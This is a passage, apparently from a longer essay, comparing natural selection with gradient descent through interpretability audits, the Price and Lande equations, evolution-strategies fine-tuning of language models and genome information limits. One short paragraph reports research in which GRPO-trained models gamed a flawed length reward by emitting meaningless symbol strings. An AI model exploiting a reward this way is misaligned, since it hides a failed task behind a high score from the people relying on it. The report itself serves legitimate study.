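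Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and he warns that they depend on what counts as one function. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of an earlier model's neurons as interpretable. Better tools and looser definitions of a function may both have contributed to the difference.

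He thinks much of the apparent confusion comes from neurons that extend their jobs step by step during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", later detected "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it had two unrelated jobs. He also retrained an old image-recognition network with an improved layout, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

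*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

Goodfire's next paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), answered the first objection with measurements. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second AI model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though this test was fairly easy because the passages that didn't activate it were random text.

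In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its output with values predicted from the description. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the lost performance they considered recoverable. They also found that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in response to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, which explains why it responds to two such different subjects. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread across more neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required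 changes to many neurons, although most of them had some connection to the fact.

The readings have some practical use. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons chosen by their descriptions could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods could. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to do so.

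### Readable parts in an unexplained whole

A model uses many neurons for each prediction, so one readable neuron explains only part of it. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92% of their model's neuron activations on each piece of text raised the loss by 2.9%. That left 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that they tested. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it needed rose about twentyfold. So the explanation of a single prediction may get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it has a clear label.

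A label may also fail outside the conditions where researchers tested it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single pattern of activity that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. Proteins that work in pairs pose a similar problem, since their effects depend on the amounts present.

These findings weaken one argument in the skull study, where Kumar and colleagues suggested that neurons with several unrelated functions are probably a consequence of fractured and entangled circuits. If such neurons are rare, there is less entanglement to explain. But a model could still be fractured if it had one neuron for counting bricks and another for counting apples, each with a single clear function, and had not learned counting as one skill. Sheppard and colleagues similarly distinguish describing a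 network's representations from judging how good they are. Nobody has yet measured how often large models duplicate a concept in this way.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be a full understanding of how models work, built up from interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. His reasons include the urgency of that work, so the change is not in itself evidence that a full understanding is impossible.

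Some researchers have tried to apply evolutionary thinking inside a single network, treating circuits as competitors that survive or disappear during training. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, started from this view and came to think that it takes the hardest part, defining a circuit, for granted. Its predictions depend on that definition, and there is no agreed way to tell where one circuit ends and the next begins.

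## Natural selection and gradient descent in one equation

The skull experiment compared two finished networks. We can also compare the processes that make such networks by calculating how far each moves in a single step. In gradient descent, the step is the slope of the loss multiplied by a learning rate. For natural selection, the usual starting point is an equation George Price published in 1970.

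### From the Price equation to Lande's equation

Suppose a population contains several types. Type $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the population and has a trait value $z_i$, such as height. Its relative fitness $w_i$ is its number of offspring divided by the population average, so its share in the next generation is $q_i w_i$. If its offspring differ from it by $\Delta z_i$, the average trait changes by

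$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i q_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i) - \sum_i q_i z_i = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The first term is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive if taller types have more offspring. The second term is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

For example, if half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall and leave one seedling each, while the other half are 12 cm tall and leave three, their relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. If seedlings grow as tall as their parents, the average height rises from 11 to 11.5 cm, and this increase of 0.5 cm equals the covariance between relative fitness and height. If poorer soil makes every seedling 0.2 cm shorter than its parent, the average rises by only 0.3 cm.

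Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, shows how two assumptions turn this into a rule for climbing. First, offspring resemble their parents on average, which removes the second term. Second, the population is bunched closely enough around its average that fitness is roughly a straight line across it. Then $w \approx 1 + \beta(z - \bar z)$, where $\beta$ is the slope of the logarithm of fitness at the average. (The logarithm appears because relative fitness is a ratio.) The covariance becomes $\beta$ times the variance of the trait. With several traits, it becomes

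$$\Delta\bar z = G\beta$$

This is Lande's equation, named after the biologist Russell Lande. $\beta$ is a list of slopes, one per trait, and $G$ is a matrix with the variances of the traits on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. $G$ includes only inherited variation, because the rest does not reach the next generation.

A step of gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed, is $\eta\beta$. It multiplies the slopes $\beta$ by a single number, $\eta$, whereas selection multiplies them by a matrix.

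Take two traits, such as arm length and leg length, each with a variance of 0.04 and with a covariance of 0.03. Suppose longer arms increase fitness and leg length doesn't matter, so $\beta = (1, 0)$. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.04 & 0.03 \\ 0.03 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.04 \\ 0.03 \end{pmatrix}$$

Plain gradient ascent with a rate of 0.04 gives (0.04, 0). Under selection, legs get longer too, because animals with long arms tend to have long legs.

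The covariance also makes some changes easier than others. If selection favours longer arms and longer legs equally, with $\beta = (1, 1)$, the step is (0.07, 0.07). If it favours longer arms and shorter legs, with $\beta = (1, -1)$, the step is only (0.01, −0.01), because few animals have that combination.

### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Programmers rarely use plain gradient descent either. Many training methods multiply the slopes by a matrix, or add something to the step. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes all of them, along with natural selection, as

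$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

The force $f$ is usually the slope of performance, and the metric $M$ rescales it. The bias $b$ covers movement that does not come directly from the current slope, and $\xi$ is noise that averages to zero.

| | Force | Metric | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | slope of fitness | covariances of the traits | changes between parent and offspring |
| Stochastic gradient descent | slope on a sample of data | one rate for all weights | none |
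| Newton's method | slope | inverse of the curvature | none |
| Adam | slope | a separate rate for each weight | momentum from earlier steps |

Newton's method takes longer steps where the slope changes slowly. Adam, one of the most widely used training methods, estimates a suitable rate for each weight from the size of its recent slopes.

Frank derives the law from the Price equation by replacing the covariance with a slope times a variance, as above. When the population shrinks towards a single point, the regression slopes become ordinary gradients, and other measures of curvature replace the variances. He stresses that the law is a notation, not an empirical hypothesis.

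That limits what the table can show. Newton's method calculates its metric from the curvature of the loss to suit the step to it, whereas a population's covariances come from its history and need not suit the direction in which fitness now increases. The two matrices occupy the same place in the formula but may have opposite effects on the speed of improvement.

Vanchurin hopes to narrow down which training method evolution most resembles. In his framework, this depends on how the trait covariances relate to the covariances of the noise in evolutionary change. One relation would make evolution like plain gradient descent, and another would make it like Adam. Biologists have measured the trait covariances many times, but nobody has directly measured the noise.

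### Random mutations that follow a slope

The earlier *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) connects the two processes without a population, using one neural network that mutates repeatedly. Each mutation adds a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. The network keeps any mutation that does not raise the loss, and keeps one that raises it by $\Delta L$ with probability $e^{-k\Delta L}$, where a larger $k$ makes acceptance less likely.

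Every mutation has an equally likely opposite, which changes each weight by the same amount in the other direction. If one of them lowers the loss slightly, the other raises it by about the same amount. Selection always keeps the first but sometimes rejects the second, so the average step lowers the loss. For small mutations, this average step is exactly a gradient descent step with learning rate $k\sigma^2/2$, and individual steps vary randomly around it.

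The noise can be much larger than the average step. In the earlier network with a single weight, the slope at the start was −16. With $k = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the average step is 0.0008, while the typical random movement per step is 0.01. Random movements partly cancel, so their total typically grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If the slope stayed the same, the steady movement would add up to as much as the typical random movement after about 156 steps.

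If the acceptance rule rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average step still points down the slope, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues also found the correspondence in simulations with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

A similar argument works for a population in which one mutation at a time either spreads to everyone or disappears. A slightly helpful mutation is a little more likely to spread than an equal change in the opposite, harmful direction, so the population moves up the fitness gradient on average. The argument can also cover many mutations at once if genes pass between individuals freely enough that each mutation's chance of spreading depends on its own effect on fitness.

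These equivalences require small mutations, a population that does not split into species, and a fitness landscape that stays fixed while the population changes. They also describe only the average step, not the noise around it. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from which training examples are sampled, whereas in evolution it comes from mutation and chance survival.

### Training methods as lineages

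Daniel Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, objects that the acceptance rule of Whitelam and colleagues comes from the physics of heat, not population genetics. He also thinks Frank's law can be used to classify a training method but not to determine whether any population could carry it out. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) starts instead from an asexual population whose genotypes are lists of real numbers, like the weights of a network. In each generation, selection multiplies each genotype's share of the population by its fitness, and then mutation adds noise with variance $\mu^2$ to every number.

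If such genotypes form a narrow, bell-shaped cluster with variance $V$, then by Lande's equation selection moves their average by $V$ times the slope of log fitness, so the variance acts as a learning rate. Mutation adds $\mu^2$ to the variance every generation, so the steps get longer until the cluster is so wide that fitness is no longer simple across it, and the calculation fails.

Grimmer's solution is to follow only part of the cluster. A bell curve can be divided into narrower bell curves whose centres are spread out, and the variance of the centres equals the variance that each part has lost. Following one part at random therefore shifts the average by a random amount with variance

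$$W = \mu^2 - (V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}})$$

A faithful simulation has to include this noise, which Grimmer identifies with genetic drift. If the learning rate stays at 0.010 and $\mu^2$ is 0.0001, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the programmer cuts the rate to 0.008 in one step, $W$ becomes 0.0021 and the standard deviation rises to 0.046. Since $W$ can't be negative, the learning rate can rise by at most $\mu^2$ per generation.

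Noise affects individual lineages but not the population as a whole. Grimmer describes a maze whose corridors all have the same fitness and whose walls are deadly. A single lineage can leave only by drifting, since there is no fitness slope to follow. Mutation, however, spreads the population steadily along every corridor until some of it reaches the exit. The sum of all the lineages, each weighted by its accumulated fitness, is exactly the whole population.

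The part can be long in one direction and thin in another, which gives each direction its own learning rate. Grimmer recovers stochastic gradient descent, approximations to Newton's method and several newer training methods by choosing the part's shape in each generation, as long as the programmer adds the matching noise.

Adam does not fit because its momentum moves it partly in the average direction of recent slopes, so it keeps going for a while even on flat ground. A population on flat ground has nothing to select and can only drift. Grimmer's altered version uses the recent slopes to stretch the cluster in their direction, so past progress can amplify the effect of a current slope but can't move the cluster without one. Adam also sets its rates using the current slope, but a cluster must have its shape before selection acts on it, so the altered version needs a second, smaller change.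 On a standard test with a narrow, curving ridge, the altered Adam still reached the peak.

The result is more specific than Frank's, but it does not mean that ordinary training simulates evolution, because people normally train networks without this noise. The modeller also chooses the shape of the cluster, and Grimmer says there is no reason to expect a real lineage to take on the shape that a given method requires. He has shown that some lineage in a large asexual population could follow the same path as the method, but not that such paths are typical.

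### Where the likeness stops

The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any population that changes. If waves carry the smaller pebbles off a beach, the equation exactly relates the rise in the average size of the remaining pebbles to the covariance between size and staying put, even though no learning takes place. The fact that two processes both fit the equation is therefore no evidence that they are alike. Lande's equation is more informative because its assumptions can fail, but it also covers only one step at a time. To predict the next generation, biologists need the new covariances, which the equation does not provide.

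Fitness also depends on the other organisms present. Suppose a tree's fitness is

$$2 + (h - \bar h) - 0.1h$$

where $h$ is its height and $\bar h$ is the average height of its neighbours. Being taller than the neighbours brings more light, and wood is costly. Each extra unit of height adds 0.9 to a tree's own fitness, so selection always favours taller trees. But the average fitness is $2 - 0.1\bar h$. As the average height goes from 5 to 15, average fitness falls from 1.5 to 0.5, even though the population has followed the slope the whole way.

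This can't happen to a network trained on a fixed loss with small enough gradient steps. It can happen when networks train against each other, because the best update for each one then depends on what the others do. Grimmer's derivation assumes that fitness depends only on the genotype and the environment, so it doesn't cover the trees.

Sexual reproduction is another difference between evolution and gradient descent. Suppose one gene has versions A and a, another has versions B and b, and A works well only with B, while a works well only with b. If organisms carry one copy of each gene and the genes are inherited independently, a cross between AB and ab gives mismatched offspring half the time. Selection in a sexual species therefore has trouble preserving a good combination, whereas a network carries all its weights into the next step. Grimmer avoids the problem by assuming that offspring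 inherit the whole genome intact, apart from mutations.

Two processes can have the same average step and still produce different solutions. In simulations by Friedlander and colleagues, additive and multiplicative mutation led to different solutions that worked equally well. Large networks allow even more such differences, because their weights can change in many directions without affecting performance.

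### Language models trained by mutation and selection

Researchers can now compare the two processes on the same large network. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with billions of weights by a method that uses no gradients. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scored the copies on a task. They then changed the original's weights by

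$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\varepsilon_n$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise in copy $n$, $Z_n$ is its score relative to the others, $N$ is 30 and $\alpha$ is a step size. Copies that scored above average pull the model towards their noise, and the rest push it away. The sum divided by $N$ is the covariance between score and mutation, the first term of the Price equation. Unlike in nature, no copy survives, and all 30 contribute to a single successor.

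The comparison was with reinforcement learning, mainly a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and gradient descent makes the better answers more likely.

One task, Countdown, required models to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers. Averaged over seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36 percentage points and GRPO by 21. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with evolution strategies, but only to 0.5% with GRPO.

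Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce this advantage in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. GRPO did better in seven of their eight comparisons, usually by a few points. For one small Llama model on Countdown, both groups got about 16% with evolution strategies, but Abdi and colleagues got 38% with GRPO, while Qiu and colleagues got at most 15%. So at least part of the difference in results seems to come from how well each group ran GRPO.

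In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found the two methods about equally accurate on four tasks, with evolution strategies slightly ahead after enough rounds. They then trained a model with four billion weights on the four tasks in turn and compared what had changed.

| | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, trained on that task alone | 75.1% | 74.5% |
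| Length of the total weight change after the first task | 87.3 | 1.0 |
| Weights left almost unchanged after the first task | 4% | 88% |
| General knowledge after all four tasks (77.5% before) | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions after all four tasks (79.7% before) | 81.9% | 78.4% |

Evolution strategies had moved the weights about 90 times as far, in a direction almost unrelated to GRPO's. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. If the scores carried no information at all, the expected squared length of the change after $T$ rounds in a model with $d$ weights would be

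$$\frac{\alpha^2 T d}{N}$$

With $\alpha = 0.00075$, $T = 100$, $d = 4$ billion and $N = 30$, this comes to 7,500, so the length should be about 87. The measured length was 87.3. After 400 rounds the length should be 173, and the measured length after the fourth task was 173.0.

Nearly all of the movement was therefore noise, and the part that taught the model the task was too small to show up in the total. This is the same imbalance as in the one-weight example, multiplied over billions of weights. Training still works because most directions have little effect on the task. Like genetic drift, the noise is weaker in larger populations. By the formula, using 300 copies instead of 30 would shorten the walk to about a third of its length.

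Hoy and colleagues also mixed the weights of the two trained models in various proportions. The mixtures did about as well as the originals, so the two solutions lie in one connected region where the loss stays low. This makes the distance between them less important. A large difference in weights doesn't show that the models solve the task by different internal steps, and the experiments didn't compare those steps.

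The noise can do some harm. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and kept testing it on everyday common sense. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but the common-sense score kept falling, to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, that score stayed steady. Evolution strategies also changed the weights about a thousand times as much as GRPO did. Qiu and colleagues had reported the opposite, that evolution strategies changed a model's outputs less than GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues' results partly supported both findings. After the first task, evolution strategies had changed the answers on that task a little less than GRPO had, but over the whole sequence of tasks they caused more change on tasks the model wasn't training on. The amount of change varied a lot between runs.

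Evolution strategies may handle a flawed reward better than GRPO does. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one, without checking whether the answers were right. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies never did this in these runs, even with no penalty.

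Their explanation is that evolution strategies reward a group of slightly different models, so a trick that works only with exact weights will fail in most of them and receive little reward. This is plausible, and it resembles Picbreeder, where a picture had more descendants if its mutants looked good. But they tested it on only one model and one simple reward, and a trick that survives small changes to the weights would still be rewarded.

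All of these models had already learned language by gradient descent, so the experiments compare two ways of adjusting a trained network. They provide little evidence about what mutation and selection would have built from scratch.

### Learning theory applied to evolution

Some researchers also use results about learning to make predictions about organisms. A central problem in machine learning is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data and then does badly on new data. Organisms could have the same problem if they adapt too closely to conditions that don't last.

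*Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) starts from the fact that natural selection and Bayes' rule have exactly the same mathematical form. Under selection alone, a type's share of the population is multiplied by its fitness, then rescaled so that the shares add up to one. In Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis is multiplied by how well it predicted the evidence, then rescaled the same way. Bayesian learning tends to avoid hypotheses more complex than the data justify, so selection should do something similar.

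They simulated organisms that respond to cues from the environment, such as temperature, according to rules with different numbers of adjustable parameters. In any one generation, the fittest organism was usually among the most complex. But it was a different one each time, because complex organisms owed much of their success to the particular cue or to chance. In the long run, the winners had about as many parameters as the rule that determined the best response, even though the simulation didn't penalize complexity.

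This happens because growth compounds over generations. A type whose fitness alternates between 1.6 and 0.4 has an average fitness of 1, but every two generations it shrinks to 64% of its earlier size. A type with a steady fitness of 0.9 shrinks only to 81% over the same period, so it gradually replaces the first. The model contains no mutation, so selection can only change the proportions of types present at the start.

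Selection can also favour generalists because members of a population live in different conditions. Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, modelled populations in which each individual meets a random environment in each generation. Their main example is immune cells, since different cells encounter different foreign molecules. They compare this to training a network on small random samples of data, where sampling noise can lead the network to solutions that work more widely.

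Genotypes that do very well in some environments and badly in others have less predictable numbers of offspring. When such genotypes are common, drift is stronger, as if the population were smaller:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + V/f^2}$$

Here $f$ is the average fitness across environments and $V$ is its variance. A population of 1,000 drifts like one of 800 if the standard deviation is half the mean, and like one of 500 if the two are equal. Because drift is stronger among specialists than among generalists, the population is more likely to move away from specialists and tends to stay longer among generalists. In simulations with 128 individuals, generalists became much more common than they did when every individual experienced the average environment. The effect was clearest at around that population size, and many natural populations are far larger.

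Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, predicts that larger genetic networks should cope better with new conditions. He bases this on double descent, a pattern found in neural networks. As a neural network gets larger, its error on new data first falls, then rises as the network becomes just large enough to memorise its training data, and then falls again if the network gets much larger still. Frank treats the connections in a gene network as its parameters, past environments as training data and new environments as test data. He therefore expects yeast to generalise better than bacteria, animals and plants better than yeast, and old gene circuits better than recent ones.

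Part of the explanation for double descent is that a very large network can fit its data in many ways, and training tends to find simple ones. This tendency is well studied for gradient descent. Frank argues that simple solutions also take up more of the space of possible networks, so a search is more likely to find them. His argument could also apply to mutation and selection, but that would need separate evidence, and the article contains no new data. A 2008 study he cites, by Parter and colleagues, supports a different cause. It found that simulated circuits coped better with new environments if they had evolved in varying ones.

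Frank's prediction also seems to conflict with Rappeport and Nitzan's model, in which selection favours organisms that are only as complex as their environment requires. Both could be right if double descent begins only at sizes far larger than those Rappeport and Nitzan simulated. One test would be to evolve simulated gene networks of many sizes in the same environments and then test them all in new ones. This would be more informative than comparing yeast with bacteria, which would not settle the matter because they differ in much more than network size.

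## The human genome and a language model's weights: what each process stores

Natural selection and gradient descent can take the same average step, but selection changes a genome, which then has to build a brain, whereas gradient descent changes the weights of the finished network. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the most important difference they know of is how much each process can store.

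The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the letters of DNA. Each base is one of four kinds, so it takes two bits to record. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, which usually take 16 bits each. For the brain, Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, assumes $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. A list of every connection would need about 37 bits per entry, enough to identify one neuron among $10^{11}$ ($\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$).

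| | Items | Bits per item | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 3 billion bases | 2 | 750 megabytes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion weights | 16 | 810 gigabytes |
| List of a brain's connections | 100 trillion connections | 37 | 460 terabytes |

The model is about a thousand times as large as the genome, and the list of the brain's connections is about 600,000 times as large as the genome, which also has to encode the rest of the body. A genome can hold such a list only for a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a full table of their connections would take about 91,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million bits.

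The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. Rules can be very short: for example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. We cannot tell from the mismatch in size how much of the brain is learned, because good enough rules could also produce complicated abilities before birth.

### Two ways to match evolution with training

Evolution mostly determined how a brain grows and learns, and experience then adjusts its connections. In AI, programmers choose the network's architecture (its layout) and its learning rule, and gradient descent sets the weights. This suggests comparing evolution to the programmers' choices and learning from experience to training, although people often compare evolution to training and the brain to the trained network.

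| Biology | First mapping | Second mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | training | the programmers' design work |
| Genome | no close counterpart | the code for training |
| Learning within a lifetime | learning from the prompt, if anything | training |
| Adult brain | trained network | trained network |

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for the second mapping in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. According to Byrnes, the evolution analogy assumes that an automated search will find the AGI's algorithm, that the search will produce most of the design, and that the resulting algorithm will be intelligent without further help from the search. He expected at least one of these assumptions to be wrong.

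One of Byrnes's reasons is historical. Engineers learned to fly by studying birds and aerodynamics, not by breeding flying machines, and people invented all the well-known learning algorithms. He thinks this makes sense because automated search is best for programs that take little computing power to run but are too complicated for a person to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run but rest on a few simple principles.

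He also points out that people keep learning as they think. Someone working on a hard problem builds on what they understood a few minutes earlier, and without that ability they would be like an amnesiac. On this view, the learning algorithm is part of the intelligence, so it has to keep running after training ends.

Language models are a difficult case for Byrnes's argument. Their weights normally stay fixed while they answer, yet they can learn a new task from examples in the prompt. Gradient descent produced this ability, called in-context learning, without anyone programming it. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3 was in some sense a learning algorithm found by automated search, but doubted that this kind would be enough for AGI. Later models have become much more capable through the same approach, so the first mapping seems more relevant than he expected.

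Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, used a version of the first mapping in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Karpathy called this "crappy evolution", meaning that it is a practical way to reach a starting point with some built-in knowledge and intelligence, on which other kinds of training can build.

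Karpathy was wary of taking the comparison further. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution built that ability in, whereas language models imitate what people have put on the internet, so he says AI companies are building "ghosts" rather than animals. Patel objected that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that DNA can't store the brain's connections and that some "miraculous compression" must be going on. But he thinks pretraining both stores facts and builds general circuits for solving problems and learning in context. He would like to remove some of the facts and keep the circuits.

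Zador thinks training a network has to do the work of both evolution and lifetime learning, and suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning".

This seems right, because neither mapping fits completely. Gradient descent resembles lifetime learning in that it adjusts connections directly. But an ordinary network starts with random weights and no useful abilities, whereas many animals are born with some. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow. If the genome supplied only an architecture and a general learning rule, the mice could not know which burrow to dig.

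### Passing a network through a small genome

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate, so evolution must have compressed it into wiring rules. He suspects that this compression is useful, because general rules are more likely to fit in a small space and to work in new situations. Genomes can be bigger than ours, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times the size.

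In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether abilities can survive such compression. They used a large network to perform a task and a small one to act as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generates the whole large network.

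The researchers trained the large network for several steps, then trained the small one to reproduce its weights. They replaced the large network's weights with the small network's approximation and repeated the process. They then tested the generated network before any further training.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy after full ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
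| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights in the digit network, accuracy fell to that level, so the small network had stored how the connections were arranged as well as their typical strengths.

The networks started ahead but did not learn faster afterwards. A network that started from the compressed digit network was even slightly slower to learn to recognise clothing. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports one case in which compression did help. A network learning to read house numbers reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data if its first layer came from the compressed photograph network, and after 4.8 if that layer was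 a direct copy of the uncompressed one. In the same version, a network compressed 492-fold played the video game Beam Rider at nearly full strength from the first game, and performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

These ratios are far below the brain's 600,000. Larger networks might allow more compression, since doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label, but the experiments do not show how much ability the networks would keep. The experiments also do not simulate evolution, because gradient descent trained both networks and the large network's learning directly changed its genome, which does not happen in animals. Another difference is that wiring in real development is partly random. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version in which the genome stores a probability distribution for each connection instead of a fixed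 strength.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) applies the idea to networks built from copies of one module. The network receives a string of ones and zeros and must determine whether the last two digits add up to an odd number, then the last three, and so on up to 40. Each time it learns one length, the researchers add another copy of the module. With 80 neurons per module, the 38 links between neighbouring modules contain $38 \times 80^2 = 243{,}200$ weights. A small network can generate all of them, and the number of parameters it needs hardly grows as the chain gets longer. When the researchers added random noise to the links, networks with generated weights were more accurate than directly trained ones if the modules had fewer than 60 neurons. With larger modules, both kinds performed well despite the noise.

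### How much selection can add in a generation

There is also a limit to how fast selection can add information to a genome. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) traces the idea to the biologist Motoo Kimura, who equated the number of deaths needed to spread a gene variant with the information gained. If half of all offspring die without reproducing, selection has halved the possibilities, which is one bit of information.

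In an early blog post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky argued that mammals can gain at most about one bit per generation, shared across the whole gene pool. He also calculated that mutation would prevent selection from maintaining more than 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA. His own simulation did not confirm this, and he added a note withdrawing the calculation, though he still thought roughly one bit per generation matched the observed pace of evolution.

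Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a much higher limit. They define information as the degree to which selection shifts the probabilities of a population's possible states away from what they would be without selection. Suppose genotype $g$ makes up a share $x_g$ of the population and has relative fitness $w_g$. If we pick a parent for the next generation, the chance of getting $g$ is $x_g$ without selection and $x_g w_g$ with it. The difference between these two distributions, in bits, is the cost of selection:

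$$C = \sum_g x_g w_g \log_2 w_g$$

If half the population has a relative fitness of 2 and the other half leaves no offspring, $C$ is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times \log_2 2 = 1$ bit, the same as in the older argument. But the next generation has many parents, and selection can influence each draw. The gain per generation is therefore limited to

$$\Delta D \le kNC$$

where $N$ is the population size and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction, or 2 if selection acts on both parents. Older derivations lacked the factor $N$ because they ignored chance.

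For example, with an effective population of 10,000, two parents and a cost of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations that would be 600 million bits, or a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened. A population can approach the limit only if selection on each site is weak, and changing conditions can reverse earlier gains. Strong selection is much less efficient. If a variant spreads from one individual to the whole population in a single generation, selection gains only one bit per unit of cost.

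Yudkowsky and Soares say selection on our ancestors could add only "a handful" of bits per generation. This is too low as a general mathematical limit, but it could be about right as an average. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) note that selection preserves at least 7% of the human genome, which would come to about 49 megabytes. If that information built up over 100 million generations, the average gain was about four bits per generation.

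However, Peck and Waxman warn that counting preserved sites is unreliable. They describe a model in which the effect of every site depends on all the others. A random genome of 5 million sites acquires only about 17 helpful mutations before any further single change would be harmful. Selection then preserves every site, so the count gives 10 million bits, even though nearly all of the sequence is still random. The count can also be too low, because many sites under very weak selection can together hold a lot of information about a trait.

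Gradient descent can store information much faster. According to Patel, Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The 405-billion-weight version can hold about 6.5 trillion bits, so training could store at most about 430,000 bits per million tokens on average. The actual figure is probably much lower, since programmers can often remove 90% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. But even a tenth of that maximum would be about 70 times the 600 bits in the example above.

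### Opposite conclusions from the same difference

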